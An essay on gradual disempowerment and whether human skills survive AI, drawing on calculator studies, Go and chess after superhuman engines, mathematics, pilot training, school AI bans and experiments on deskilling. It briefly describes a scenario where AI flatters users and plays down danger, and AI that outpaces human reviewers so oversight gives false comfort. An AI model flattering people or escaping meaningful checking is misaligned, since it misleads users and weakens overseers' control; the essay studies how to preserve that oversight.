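In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, doubts that gradual disempowerment would reach everyone. He agrees that wages could disappear, but argues that somebody would still own the companies, the land and the computers, and by default those owners would be human. They could use aligned AI to invest their money and warn them of threats. If AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax those wages. A commenter on the online version of *Gradual Disempowerment* similarly points out that shareholders often have little idea what their companies are doing but still receive the profits.

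This is a strong objection to the claim that all humans would lose power. Davidson accepts, however, that power could become extremely concentrated. He guesses that all humans losing power in a world that had solved alignment is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI, though this is a personal judgement from what he calls rough notes. For a nurse with no savings, it may make little difference whether a few owners or no humans at all control the economy. But the distinction matters a great deal when choosing a remedy, because spreading ownership would help against concentration but might not help if owners themselves had lost control.

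Owners could lose control if formal power stopped bringing real power. Officials in Britain still collect taxes in the King's name, but he doesn't decide how to spend them. A future shareholder might likewise own an AI-run company on paper and have no practical way to direct it. But powerful people usually notice when they are losing power, and many of them resist. British monarchs did not lose theirs quietly. Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I and executed him in 1649, and James II lost his throne in 1688.

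Property also depends on a state that enforces it. Workers who lose their savings can earn more, but people who live entirely on investments cannot if nobody needs their work. They would have to rely on courts and police to protect what they own, and those might themselves run on AI. Calling that AI "aligned" doesn't specify whether it would obey the institution, its current leaders or the public, whose interests can conflict.

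Voters can also defend themselves, as long as elections still determine who governs. They could demand a share in AI companies, or AI advisers that work for them and not for the government. These measures would do the most good if voters secured them while the state still needed their work and taxes.

Davidson thinks leaders could also agree to limit harmful competition. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, they deal with each other repeatedly, and truthful AI could show them where the competition was heading. He also tries to make the best case against his own view. In this scenario, about 20 leading AI companies and several groups of countries compete, and hundreds of smaller firms adapt the models for customers. People come to prefer AI that flatters them and plays down the danger, and those who want the truth become a shrinking minority. This could happen even if no AI seeks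 power, but people would have to keep choosing bad advisers when better ones are available, and social media gives some reason to think that many would.

His last objection is that a gradual process gives people time to respond. Once it has begun, they will understand the problem better and have more capable AI to help. That is a good reason not to settle every detail now, but the objection is weaker if the early stages also reduce people's ability to respond, as Sahoo expects.

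Boudreaux suggests watching how often humans override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision an AI system handles. A ministry could start recording all of this now. If officials overrode 10% of recommendations one year and 1% five years later, though, the AI might have improved, or the officials might have stopped checking. To find out which, the ministry would need people who can still judge a case without the AI's help.

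## The case that skills change rather than disappear

People have already given up many skills to machines without losing control of anything important. Hardly anyone now uses a slide rule or works out square roots by hand. In the 1940s and 1950s, the American agency that became NASA employed people, many of them women, as "computers" to do calculations for its engineers. Electronic machines ended that job, but Dorothy Vaughan, who ran one of the groups, learned the programming language FORTRAN and taught it to colleagues. Their knowledge of calculation then helped them program the new machines.

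Optimists expect AI to change people's skills rather than eliminate them. People would stop doing what machines do better and learn to do something harder with the results. For example, an official who no longer drafts vaccine rules might get better at deciding what the rules should achieve. School arithmetic and board games are good tests of this idea because researchers have measured human skill in both after machines surpassed people.

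### Calculators in the classroom

In 1982, fewer than 20% of American elementary teachers let pupils use calculators in mathematics lessons (Ellington, 2000, *Effects of Hand-Held Calculators on Precollege Students in Mathematics Classes*). A common worry was that children who used calculators would never learn to calculate. That would be *never-skilling*, which means failing to learn a skill because a machine did the work that people would have learned it from. *Deskilling* means losing an existing skill through lack of practice.

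Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart combined 79 studies in *Effects of Hand-Held Calculators in Precollege Mathematics Education* (1986). The studies typically compared the test scores of classes that used calculators with those of classes that did not. To put different tests on one scale, a meta-analysis like this divides the gap between the groups' average scores by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. The result is called an effect size. An effect size of 0.3 would mean that the average pupil with a calculator did better than about 62% of pupils without one.

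Hembree and Dessart found that average pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary lessons got better at written arithmetic and at solving problems. In fourth grade, however, when American children are nine or ten, sustained calculator use seemed to hold back average pupils' basic skills.

Ellington updated their work with 53 studies from 1984 to 2000, which gave her 307 effect sizes. The direction of her pooled effects depended on whether pupils could also use calculators in the test.

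| Skill and pupils | Test with calculators | Test without calculators |
|---|---|---|
| Basic operations, low ability | Better | Better |
| Basic operations, average ability, up to grade 8 | Better | No clear effect |
| Basic operations, average ability, high school | Better | Better |
| Basic operations, high ability | Better | No clear effect |
| Problem solving, all grades | Better | Better |

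No group in the table did worse, though pooling all grades up to the eighth could hide a problem in one of them. In a 2003 journal article covering 54 studies, Ellington also concluded that calculators had not hindered pupils' skills.

But these pupils still had ordinary lessons in how to calculate. Although the studies show that children can learn arithmetic when calculators are available, they don't show that children would learn it if schools stopped teaching it. There is also little evidence about lasting effects. Ellington had too few results to conclude firmly whether pupils retained their skills, and could not analyse whether they transferred them to new kinds of problem. In 2008 the US National Mathematics Advisory Panel found only 11 studies that met its standards. These showed that calculators had little or no effect on calculation, problem solving or understanding over periods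 of up to a year.

It is less clear whether pupils also built other skills. *The Impact of Electronic Calculators on Educational Performance*, a 1980 review of 34 studies, found gains in computation, especially when pupils could use calculators in the test, but little evidence that pupils understood concepts better. Calculators save time in lessons, but pupils learn something harder only if a teacher uses that time to teach it.

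### Go and chess after machines became unbeatable

Professional Go is a tougher test, because its players had spent their lives on a skill at which a machine suddenly surpassed them. In March 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol four games to one. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million professional moves from between 1950 and 2021, taken from the first 60 moves of each game.

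For every move, they had KataGo, another superhuman Go program, choose its own move in the same position. They then compared the chances of winning after each move:

Decision quality = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the human's move).

Human moves in Go can be scored against those of the program KataGo. If KataGo's move would win 54% of the time and the human's 51%, the human's move scores 97. Scores changed little in the 66 years before AlphaGo, then rose sharply, by about 0.6 points for an ordinary move, after superhuman programs arrived in 2016 and 2017. A player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so against an opponent who had not improved, this would add up to very roughly 18 percentage points in the chance of winning.

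Players also became more original. Shin and colleagues looked for the move at which each game first departed from every sequence in their records. After AlphaGo, that move came earlier in the game. It also improved, from about 0.61 points below other moves by the same player at the same stage to about 0.09 below.

Players seem to have learned something general from the machine rather than just memorising its answers, and they used it without a computer's help during the game. When Shin and colleagues removed the roughly 40% of human moves that matched KataGo's choice, the remaining moves had still improved. Moves 21 to 50 improved too, and players could hardly have memorised the best replies there, because 99% of games have left all known sequences by move 21. Professionals also replied better just after an opponent had made a move that KataGo would not have chosen.

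The study has no comparison group of professionals who never saw the new programs, so it can't rule out other causes. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to take that possibility seriously. It measures how much the fate of each part of the board depends on the others. It builds a network from groups of stones and disputed areas, and uses the largest eigenvalue of the network's matrix of connections as a measure of tension. When tension is high, one move can affect several fights.

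Tension in professional Go games was fairly stable from 1980 to 2007, began to rise after 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and has since stayed above its earlier level. Go programs were improving in 2008 but were still much weaker than professionals, so superhuman play cannot have started the rise. Players' error rates climb through the late middle of the game as fights accumulate, while the engines' rates stay low. Cerioli and colleagues conclude that people have learned to play more complex positions but still find them harder to handle than engines do.

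Some of the change in style may not last. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026) reports that superhuman AI caused only a modest and short-lived disruption when compared against four centuries of recorded Go. The variety of openings had peaked in the early 1980s and was falling long before AlphaGo.

Computers overtook the best human chess players around the turn of the century, and critics worry that everyone now plays alike. *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) found that players on one online platform used a less diverse set of openings if they had more experience of AI feedback. In a survey of chess experts for *Mixture of Masters* (2026), 60% agreed that heavy reliance on AI had flattened differences in style. All of them said that surprise still matters when people play each other. Individuals can therefore get better while the group loses variety, which would matter more for a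 scientific field looking for new ideas than for a tournament.

### Why players kept training

Lee Sedol retired in 2019 rather than keep training, and told the news agency Yonhap that AI was an opponent he could not defeat. He later complained to MIT Technology Review that he had learned Go as an art, and that copying moves from an answer key is not art (quoted in towforce, 2026, *Article*, a post on a computer-chess forum).

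Most other professionals kept playing, because their rivals are human. A Go title goes to the best human player, who is still worth watching and sponsoring. Professionals also train daily with programs such as KataGo, which can help them beat their rivals. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that the top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, matches AI's choice more than 37% of the time. That rate does not by itself show copying, because about 40% of the professional opening moves in the study by Shin and colleagues matched KataGo's choice, and most of those games were played before AlphaGo existed.

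In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo beat the Go program KataGo by two games to one, with a head start of two stones, worth about 18 points. 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) puts his chance of winning at 99% at the start of the last game, but such estimates assume that both sides will play as well as the machine. In Lantz's *go lives*, the Go teacher Nate Morse says that the program FineArt wins about 90% of its casual games against professionals who have the same head start. KataGo was also limited to 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during its opponent's turn, as 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) explains, while Shin had five hours per game.

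He prepared specifically for KataGo. After a fight lost him the first game, he opened the second with a long, complicated sequence that fills a whole corner and leaves less space where he could get into trouble. KataGo treated the sequence as a difficult fight for its opponent, but he had already memorised the answers by studying with it. Human champions could therefore still find new skills to develop ten years after AlphaGo.

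Rich fans organised the match, and the winner received 250 million won and a car. There would have been little to watch without the head start, so the organisers designed a contest in which human skill still made a difference.

Morse also thinks Shin Jin-seo was at least as good as KataGo at reading, which means working out what happens if each side plays a certain series of moves. In his view, KataGo was far better at judging which of the resulting positions was best. If he is right, machines overtook people at judgement first in Go, whereas many accounts of how skills will change assume that machines will do the calculation and people will supply the judgement.

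### If theorems were never the product

Some mathematicians think their subject can adapt because proving theorems was only ever part of it. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston's remark that "the product of mathematics is clarity and understanding". Bessis distinguishes official mathematics, in which people deduce theorems from axioms, from the "secret" mathematics of intuition that lets them find and understand those theorems.

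His main example is one of his own best theorems, which took only a few pages of fairly ordinary algebra to prove. The difficult part was sensing that something like it should be true, and then finding definitions that made it easy to state. Other mathematicians adopted those definitions, which appeared in a 700-page book. But he got much more credit from mathematicians for a different paper, in which he used one of the definitions to settle a famous conjecture.

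Bessis thinks AI could therefore destroy mathematics as a profession while barely affecting what makes it valuable. Universities give the best jobs to people who prove hard theorems, and that system breaks down if a machine can prove them. His example shows convincingly that a proof can be the easy part, but not that finding good definitions will remain a human skill, since AI might learn to do that too.

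*Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (Avigad, 2026) uses one case to show the difference between a proof and its value to people. A group of mostly young researchers had spent almost two years writing a formal proof of Maryna Viazovska's theorem about the densest way to pack spheres in eight dimensions. Then a company, Math Inc., secretly had its AI agent finish it. Nobody had doubted the theorem, so Avigad considers the finished formal proof close to worthless by itself. The group had wanted to understand the result better and to build a library that others could use. Its leaders worried that nobody would do that work once the company had declared the project complete. The company later agreed to share the credit and help improve the code.

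Jeremy Avigad, who directs an American institute for computer-aided reasoning in mathematics, wants mathematicians to take charge of AI and use it for the mathematics they already care about. In *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?* (Avigad, 2026), he compares the present with the period after 1888, when Richard Dedekind argued for defining numbers through axioms. Mathematicians who preferred explicit calculation resisted for decades. As late as 1964, Carl Ludwig Siegel feared that "senseless abstraction" would kill mathematics before the end of the century, but mathematics survived and the abstract style became normal.

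That precedent supports the claim that mathematicians can learn to value different work. But people invented the abstract style and had to understand it to use it, whereas someone can now get an answer from AI without understanding it. Avigad reports that colleagues worry less about their jobs than about losing the experience of thinking, because it is hard to struggle with a question when ChatGPT can answer it in seconds.

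In *Math after AI* (Windows on Theory), Boaz Barak thinks mathematicians could again come to value different work, such as teaching, explaining and following their curiosity. In the 16th century, Italian mathematicians won jobs by beating rivals in equation-solving duels, so they kept their formulas secret. Euclid is famous as much for organising known results as for finding new ones. Barak also thinks it would be unwise to leave the choice of questions entirely to machines, since nobody can tell in advance which ones will matter. He notes that G. H. Hardy wrote in 1940 that nobody had found a warlike use for number theory, which later became the basis of much modern cryptography.

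Barak also expects people to keep up with what AI discovers. Undergraduates can learn quantum mechanics because earlier scientists compressed centuries of work into a few powerful concepts, and AI could do the same for its own results. People might not follow every step, just as nobody now checks a computer's multiplication. This is plausible if people ask for explanations and reward the AI systems that give good ones. Human scientists had to make their ideas teachable to persuade colleagues and train successors, but AI systems could build on one another's results without making them teachable to people.

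### Where the precedents stop

A calculator replaces a few operations and leaves the rest to its user. A pupil still has to decide whether a problem calls for multiplication, and can estimate that 19 × 21 is about 400 to catch a slip that gave 3,990. An AI agent, by contrast, can choose the method, carry it out and write the report. Calculators also don't design better calculators, and schools had decades to adjust to a machine that still did much the same thing.

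Games are a limited precedent for other skills. Their rules are fixed, so a lesson learned from KataGo stays useful, whereas a ministry faces new diseases and new laws. Tournaments ban computers during play, which gives players a reason to acquire unaided skill. A hospital that banned a better diagnostic system to preserve its doctors' skills would harm its patients. Nobody outside the game needs a human to win, so society loses little if the best human player is weaker than a computer. Avigad finds the survival of professional chess "small comfort" because schools don't require children to study chess for 13 years, and few people can earn a living by teaching it. Many academic mathematicians, by contrast, have jobs because students in engineering and other fields need their courses.

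Chess also shows that skill in working with a machine may not last. In 2005 two American amateurs using three ordinary computers won an online tournament that allowed any combination of people and machines, finishing ahead of grandmasters who also used computers. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, concluded that people who worked well with a machine could beat both stronger machines and stronger players. Chess engines have since become so strong that a human partner adds little or nothing in most games.

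The precedents apply only if AI leaves people some important work for long enough that they can learn to do it. METR's finding that time horizons double about every 3.6 months makes this hard to count on. If that pace continued through a four-year degree, horizons would double about 13 times, so a first-year student could not safely assume that work AI can't quite do yet would still need people by graduation. A slower pace, or a lasting human advantage in choosing goals, would make the optimists' case much stronger.

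People would also have to keep learning some of what the machine does, as the pupils in the calculator studies did, so that they could still check its results. The systems would have to be good at teaching people as well as at doing the work. KataGo became popular with Go players partly because it estimates the score in points, which is how people judge a game, so players could learn from its answers.

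Someone would have to pay for people to practise without AI. Fans, sponsors and prize money support Go players even though machines play better, but officials who practise judging vaccine trials without AI would have no paying audience.

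## Which human skills the transition would need, and how to keep them

If the public pays officials to practise without AI, it has to choose which skills are worth the money. Some may matter only during the transition, the period after AI has taken on much of society's skilled work but before it is settled who or what holds final authority. For example, a health ministry might badly need human epidemiologists in 2030, while it is deciding how far to trust the AI that would replace them, even if it could manage without them in 2060.

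### Decisions that come before trustworthy advice

AI that could do researchers' work would probably compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade, according to Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). As an illustration, the paper describes the changes of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times faster. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, thought even a 24-hour deadline would have led to a much riskier decision. Faster technology wouldn't make people think faster, and treaty talks might still take years.

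Some decisions will come too early for superintelligence to help with them. A politician or company head, for example, could use AI of middling ability to seize control of a country, and would then also control any superintelligence that came later. Many people who expect superintelligence think alignment is the only problem worth preparing for, because no other preparation will matter if superintelligence has the wrong goals, and people can ask it to solve everything else if it has the right ones. Forethought accepts this reasoning for some problems. Searching for new drugs by hand, for instance, has limited value if AI will soon do it far faster.

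Other opportunities will be gone before good advice is available. Governments are already setting norms for autonomous weapons, and such norms can last. The last major agreement on outer space has stayed in force almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. The United States and China could each promise to share power if they win the race to superintelligence, but they have a reason to promise only while neither knows who will win, because the winner no longer gains by sharing. Suppose each country values its share of the world's resources at the square root of that share, because the first gains matter most. A guaranteed 20% is then worth about 0.45, while a 20% chance of everything is worth 0.2.

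Training people also takes years. If humans still make the important decisions after superintelligence arrives, they will rely partly on what they learned beforehand, and they may not have time to catch up.

This case for preparing early doesn't depend on the forecast that a century of progress will happen in a decade. Even if progress were much slower, someone could still seize power before trustworthy advice existed, and a treaty would still be easier to sign before the race was over. Getting good AI advice early would weaken the case more than slower progress would. AI forecasters had matched professionals by the summer of 2026, and Forethought wants officials to get AI advisers sooner. But it also warns that leaders may follow only the advice they find appealing, just as many already choose human advisers for their loyalty.

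### The skills those decisions require

Forethought mostly recommends better institutions and tools, and doesn't list the skills people would need. Its examples imply several of them.

**Setting goals and trade-offs.** Someone has to write down what an AI system should do when its instructions conflict. Suppose a system must obey both the US Constitution and the President, and the President gives an order that may be unconstitutional. If obeying an unconstitutional order is k times as bad as refusing a lawful one, the system should refuse whenever the chance that the order is unconstitutional is above 1/(1 + k). That threshold is 50% when k = 1 and 10% when k = 9. An AI can calculate the threshold, but the choice of k depends on how much people fear a president who breaks the law compared with an AI that disobeys lawful orders.

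**Framing a question precisely.** Forethought suggests agreeing in advance on a trigger for emergency plans, such as AI having automated 50% of the labour of machine learning researchers. By September 2026, Claude's share of Anthropic's code had long passed 50%, but Claude led only 26% of its research work, about halfway to the trigger. Whoever drafts such a rule has to specify what counts as labour before companies have a reason to argue about it.

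**Statistical reasoning about risk.** Cheaper gene synthesis could make engineered diseases easier to produce, so a ministry might have AI screen DNA orders. Suppose 100 orders in a million are dangerous, and the AI flags 99% of those and 1% of the harmless ones. It would flag 99 dangerous orders and 9,999 harmless ones, so only about one in 100 flagged orders would be dangerous. An official who thought each flagged order was 99% likely to be dangerous would close many laboratories by mistake.

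Officials would need to be able to judge whether an AI's evidence supports its claim. Suppose an AI adviser recommends a vaccine for the whole country because districts that adopted it early had 30% fewer deaths. An official should ask whether those districts were already richer or younger than the rest. If a second AI system disagrees, she also has to work out what further data would show which is right.

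**Negotiation.** AI could help the United States and China find terms for sharing power. Forethought describes AI delegates that exchange secret information, produce a deal and then forget everything else. Human negotiators would still have to decide what their country is willing to give up, and whether they could defend the deal at home.

**Running essential systems without AI.** Suppose a health ministry finds a fault in its AI during a vaccination campaign and switches it off. Staff have to work out who is due a second dose, keep the vaccine cold and move supplies to clinics that are running short, perhaps for weeks.

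People can run a campaign like this only if they can do the work themselves. Judging evidence and reasoning about risk also require some of that ability. In *Training Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (2026), the mathematician Thomas Koberda points out that almost anyone can get a sophisticated but subtly wrong proof from an AI, while finding the flaw may take years of training. He thinks good judgement requires technical proficiency, but not the ability to carry out every difficult argument unaided. By the same reasoning, an official who assesses vaccine trials doesn't have to design them as well as an AI can, but she should have designed and analysed a few.

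Setting goals, framing questions and negotiating depend less on doing the AI's work. A citizen can have a sensible opinion about k without knowing how to train a model. But people who have never seen how a rule works in practice will find it hard to foresee the effects of their choices, so some experience helps here too.

### The argument for a reserve of experts

Nobody knows exactly which skills the transition will need, so we can't save resources by keeping only those. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), who both work in the mathematics department of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argue that this uncertainty is a reason to support mathematicians. They also give more ordinary reasons to expect continued demand for mathematicians, such as students' preference for human teachers and endowments that universities generally can't spend on anything else.

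In a summary from later in October, Etingof and Gerovitch compare mathematicians to a fire department. They argue that society should pay mathematicians to keep working, as it pays firefighters between fires. Nobody can predict which expertise society will need most, and expertise takes years of training and research to acquire, so society can't develop it after an emergency begins. Experts also need constant practice to stay good, so society can't train them once and call them back decades later. Mathematics is a suitable field to maintain this way because so many sciences and industries use it.

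An *expertise reserve* of this kind could disappear without anyone deciding to abolish it. Suppose a profession loses 5% of its members each year and admits nobody. After ten years 60% remain (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60), so the decline is easy to overlook at first. After twenty years 36% remain. If the profession then starts admitting students who need eight years of training, it will be down to 24% of its original size before the first of them is ready. A reserve of 1,000 people with the same rate of loss needs only 50 newcomers a year to stay the same size.

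Koberda reports that Tsimerman, a well-known mathematician, no longer takes graduate students because he worries that a conventional research project might prepare them for a career that no longer exists in recognisable form. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who fears a future in which mathematics has "no corresponding community of human experts".

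The comparison with firefighters is imperfect because fires are common enough for a city to estimate how large a fire department it needs, while nobody can make such an estimate for emergencies that call for advanced algebra. Chemists, historians and nurses could also say that nobody knows when society will need them, and a government can't keep every profession at its present size. The argument therefore supports preserving a wide range of skills better than it supports keeping any particular number of mathematicians. In *The Future of Mathematics*, Avigad (2026) makes a more specific case for his own subject, which he considers essential for using AI safely and keeping control over decisions.

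A more serious objection is that human experts may be too weak to check the best AI, in which case keeping them would only give people false comfort. Runge (2026) writes in *On AI and Progress in Mathematics* that AI systems now surpass even the best human mathematicians at both proving and validating results. Suppose 20% of an AI's major proposals contain a serious error. If human reviewers catch 90% of such errors and raise no false alarms, their approval lowers the chance of an error to about 2%. If they catch only 15%, their approval lowers it only to about 18%. A minister who trusted the weaker reviewers as much as the stronger ones would be much less safe than she thought.

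One reply is that a reserve of experts has uses besides checking the most advanced results. They could run older, simpler methods if the ministry switched off its AI, and they could teach the next generation. They could also refuse to approve anything they couldn't follow, and ask for an explanation in smaller steps. Koberda calls this function "epistemic redundancy", meaning that people exercise their own judgement alongside the machine's and can question or overrule it. He accepts that AI may eventually do all of this better.

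This is a good argument for having a reserve, but it gives no reason to trust the reserve's approval of frontier AI. To find out how reliable that approval is, a ministry could plant known errors in AI reports and count how many its experts catch. If they catch too few, the ministry should delegate less to AI or train the experts better.

Mathematicians also disagree about whether members of such a reserve should use AI. Windows on Theory describes Weinreich's call for departments to reserve posts for mathematicians who avoid it. Etingof and Gerovitch would rather hiring committees valued a theorem the same whether or not AI helped prove it, and judged candidates through talks and long conversations. People who avoid AI are more likely to manage if it fails, but they will probably know less about how it behaves than people who use it every day. Koberda would have every graduate student work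 without AI when the aim is to build or test an ability, and with it for much of their research.

### Flying by hand

Airlines have decades of experience with this problem, because automation does most of the flying but pilots still have to take over when it fails. In 2017 the American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), said that airline policies should encourage pilots to fly manually when conditions allow (Werfelman, 2017). It added recommended practices in *Flightpath Management* (2022). In a draft of that guidance, the FAA warned that pilots might not get enough manual practice to be ready when they must fly manually at once, according to AVweb's *FAA Urges More Stick Time For Airline, Charter Pilots*. The European regulator, EASA, revised its own bulletin, *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), but the bulletin's recommendations are not mandatory.

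Practising on a scheduled flight could put passengers at some risk, so ACT ARC, a committee that advises the FAA on training, recommended that airlines formally assess that risk before setting their policies. Practising in a simulator avoids the risk, but it costs money and takes pilots away from scheduled flights.

Part of the support for the guidance is professional opinion. RASG-PA's *Manual Flight Operations*, a safety advisory for the Americas, describes a survey of 5,650 people, who generally thought that pilots can lose manual skills without regular practice. The survey did not test anyone's flying. It is also unclear how much practice is enough. The FAA's 2017 alert advises against fixed quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports them.

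A ministry could copy the airlines by having officials decide some cases without AI on quiet days. Pilots can rehearse known failures, such as losing the autopilot, but the ministry would have to work out for itself what an emergency might involve.

### Assigning people work for practice

In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind propose that the software that divides work between people and machines should also give people practice. They start from a problem that automation engineers have known about since the 1980s. If machines do all the routine work, people step in only for the hardest cases, without the experience that routine work would have given them. The software would therefore occasionally give people tasks that AI could do more efficiently. It would also track what junior staff can do, give them work slightly beyond that level, and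 withdraw the AI's help as they improve.

Tomašev and colleagues describe the downside as "minor inefficiencies". Suppose a ministry decides 10,000 vaccine injury claims a year, and AI gets 2% of claims wrong while officials get 5% wrong. If the ministry gives officials 200 claims for practice, it should expect six more errors a year, plus the cost of the officials' time. Six errors is a small number, but each one matters to the person whose claim was wrongly decided. The ministry could reduce the harm by having AI decide the same claims separately and sending any disagreements to a senior official. This would also help officials learn from their mistakes, though they might take less care if they knew AI would check their work.

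The proposal is plausible, but it doesn't include a trial showing that people keep their skills this way, or how many practice tasks they need. It also gives the software a lot of influence over which skills people keep. If an AI system always handled the politically sensitive claims itself, for instance, officials would practise only on the easy ones. A ministry could avoid this by choosing some of the practice cases at random.

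Etingof and Gerovitch propose something similar for mathematics. In their research lab, students and a faculty member would first discuss a problem among themselves and take notes. The faculty member would then ask an AI to respond to the notes, and each student would check a different part of the response. Walker, Fesler and colleagues, who reviewed research on AI in education for Stanford University in November 2026, report that working independently before consulting AI can reduce people's trust in it. Lower trust could make students check the response more carefully, but it could also lead them to reject good answers.

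### Oral examinations

People who practise a skill still need a way to show that they have it. A doctoral thesis used to be reasonable evidence of its author's ability, but a student can now get much of one from AI. Etingof and Gerovitch therefore want oral examinations alongside supervised written ones. Koberda would give more weight to the thesis defence, where examiners could change one of the assumptions in a theorem and ask what goes wrong. The same method would work for a medical officer who had approved an AI's vaccine plan, whom examiners could ask how she would change it if the vaccine protected people for only six months.

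Oral examinations take a lot of staff time. If two examiners spend 20 minutes on each of 200 students, they need about 133 hours between them. Some people also perform badly for reasons unrelated to their knowledge, such as nerves, a disability or having to speak a second language, while confident speakers may seem to know more than they do. Koberda therefore wants examiners to treat the defence as one piece of evidence among several. He also says it will probably take research and many years of experience to find out how students can use AI and still learn what they need. An examination encourages people to learn, but they can forget everything they learned unless someone examines them again.

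### Limits on AI in schools

In September 2026 the two largest American school districts restricted students' use of AI. New York City began a one-year moratorium on generative AI for pupils from preschool to eighth grade (usually age 13 or 14). It affects nearly 600,000 pupils, about two-thirds of the total (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First*, 2026). Teachers may still use AI to plan lessons, and the city allows exceptions for some pupils, including those with disabilities and English learners. Up to 50,000 high school students can take part in supervised pilots. In one, students spend no more than 20 minutes a week with an AI mathematics coach that prompts them to explain their reasoning.

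Los Angeles blocked generative AI on school laptops and tablets for all its students, an estimated 378,000. Dale explains in *LAUSD students barred from AI use* that students can still use AI for schoolwork on their own devices, unless they sign in with a school account. Klein (2026) adds in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* that such bans are technically very difficult because so many digital tools now include AI. America's two largest school districts, including Los Angeles, had already banned ChatGPT soon after its release in late 2022. Both had begun moving towards more permissive policies by August 2023, according to Tech Policy Press' *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*.

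The restrictions are meant to prevent never-skilling, since a child who has AI write every essay may never learn to write one, but they also prevent uses that might help. Walker and colleagues found 52 studies strong enough to show cause and effect. AI appeared more likely to help students learn when they used it to understand new material than when it did their work for them, though neither use helped consistently. This gives some support to banning AI-written homework, but less to banning AI tutors as well. The studies provide little evidence about lasting effects, and most of the new ones took place outside American schools.

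New York plans to study the moratorium and publish recommendations for later years. The effect will be hard to isolate because the ban covers all the younger grades at once and began at the same time as new limits on screen time. Researchers could compare New York's pupils with similar pupils in districts without a ban, using tests in which pupils cannot use AI.

Even if the ban works, pupils will eventually need to learn how to question an AI's answers. The Stimson Center's *Don't Tread on Me* argues that Congress should link school funding to teaching people to use AI without giving up their own judgement, because citizens who can't question AI will find it harder to hold a government accountable when it uses AI. New York's high school students will get two 45-minute lessons on AI this school year, and those lessons must also cover bias, ethics and careers.

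## Does relying on AI weaken people's own judgement?

Limits on AI in schools and paid practice for officials are both based on the assumption that people who rely on AI get worse at thinking without it. Researchers can test this, but many instead measure how well people perform with AI's help. If a ministry official used AI to produce excellent assessments of vaccine trials for years, readers couldn't tell from her reports whether she could still assess a trial on her own.

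### What would count as evidence

A convincing study would test people's unaided judgement before and after they had used AI, and compare them with similar people who hadn't used it. Suppose officials score 80 out of 100 when assessing a set of vaccine trials before they get an AI system, and 74 on a second set without its help a year later. The second set may have been harder. If officials in a department without the system took the same two tests and fell from 80 to 76, the estimated effect of AI is (74 − 80) − (76 − 80) = −2 points, a third of the apparent loss. The estimate is most trustworthy if the department that got the system was chosen at random, because otherwise the departments may differ in other ways.

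A real fall in unaided scores may mean people have lost the skill (deskilling), which takes practice to reverse. Or an official may still have the skill but try less hard because she expects the AI to catch her mistakes, in which case her score should recover as soon as she has a reason to try. Never-skilling doesn't show up as a fall, because people who never learned to assess a trial have no earlier score. Researchers have to compare them with people who learned without AI.

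### Learners who let AI do the work

The clearest results concern people learning something new. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey. Some classes practised mathematics with a version of GPT-4 that worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Others used a tutor based on the same model, which withheld the answers and gave hints that teachers had helped prepare. The remaining classes had only their books and notes.

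During practice, pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than pupils with only books, and pupils with the tutor scored 127% higher. Everyone then took an exam without AI. Pupils who had used the chatbot scored 17% lower than the book group, while pupils who had used the tutor did about as well as the book group. Withholding the answers therefore removed most of the harm, but the tutor group's gains in practice didn't carry over to the exam. The exam came at the end of the same session, so it doesn't show what pupils remembered months later.

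Adults learning at work had a similar problem. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks using Trio, a collection of ready-made code that none of them had used before. A randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant that was able to write all the code on request. They all had up to 35 minutes for the tasks and then took a quiz without AI.

The AI group was not significantly faster, and it learned less. Anthropic's summary of the experiment gives average quiz scores of 50% with AI and 67% without. The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points, slightly less than the 17 those averages imply. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, probably because people without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them. This is worrying because people need to find errors when they check an AI's work.

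Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of how people used the assistant and sorted them into six groups.

| How people used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
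| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Had it write the code, then asked about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

These groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the AI. A curious programmer may ask more questions and also remember more, so the table can't show that asking questions caused the better scores. It does show that some people with access to AI learned a lot and needed only a few minutes more than those who had the AI write everything.

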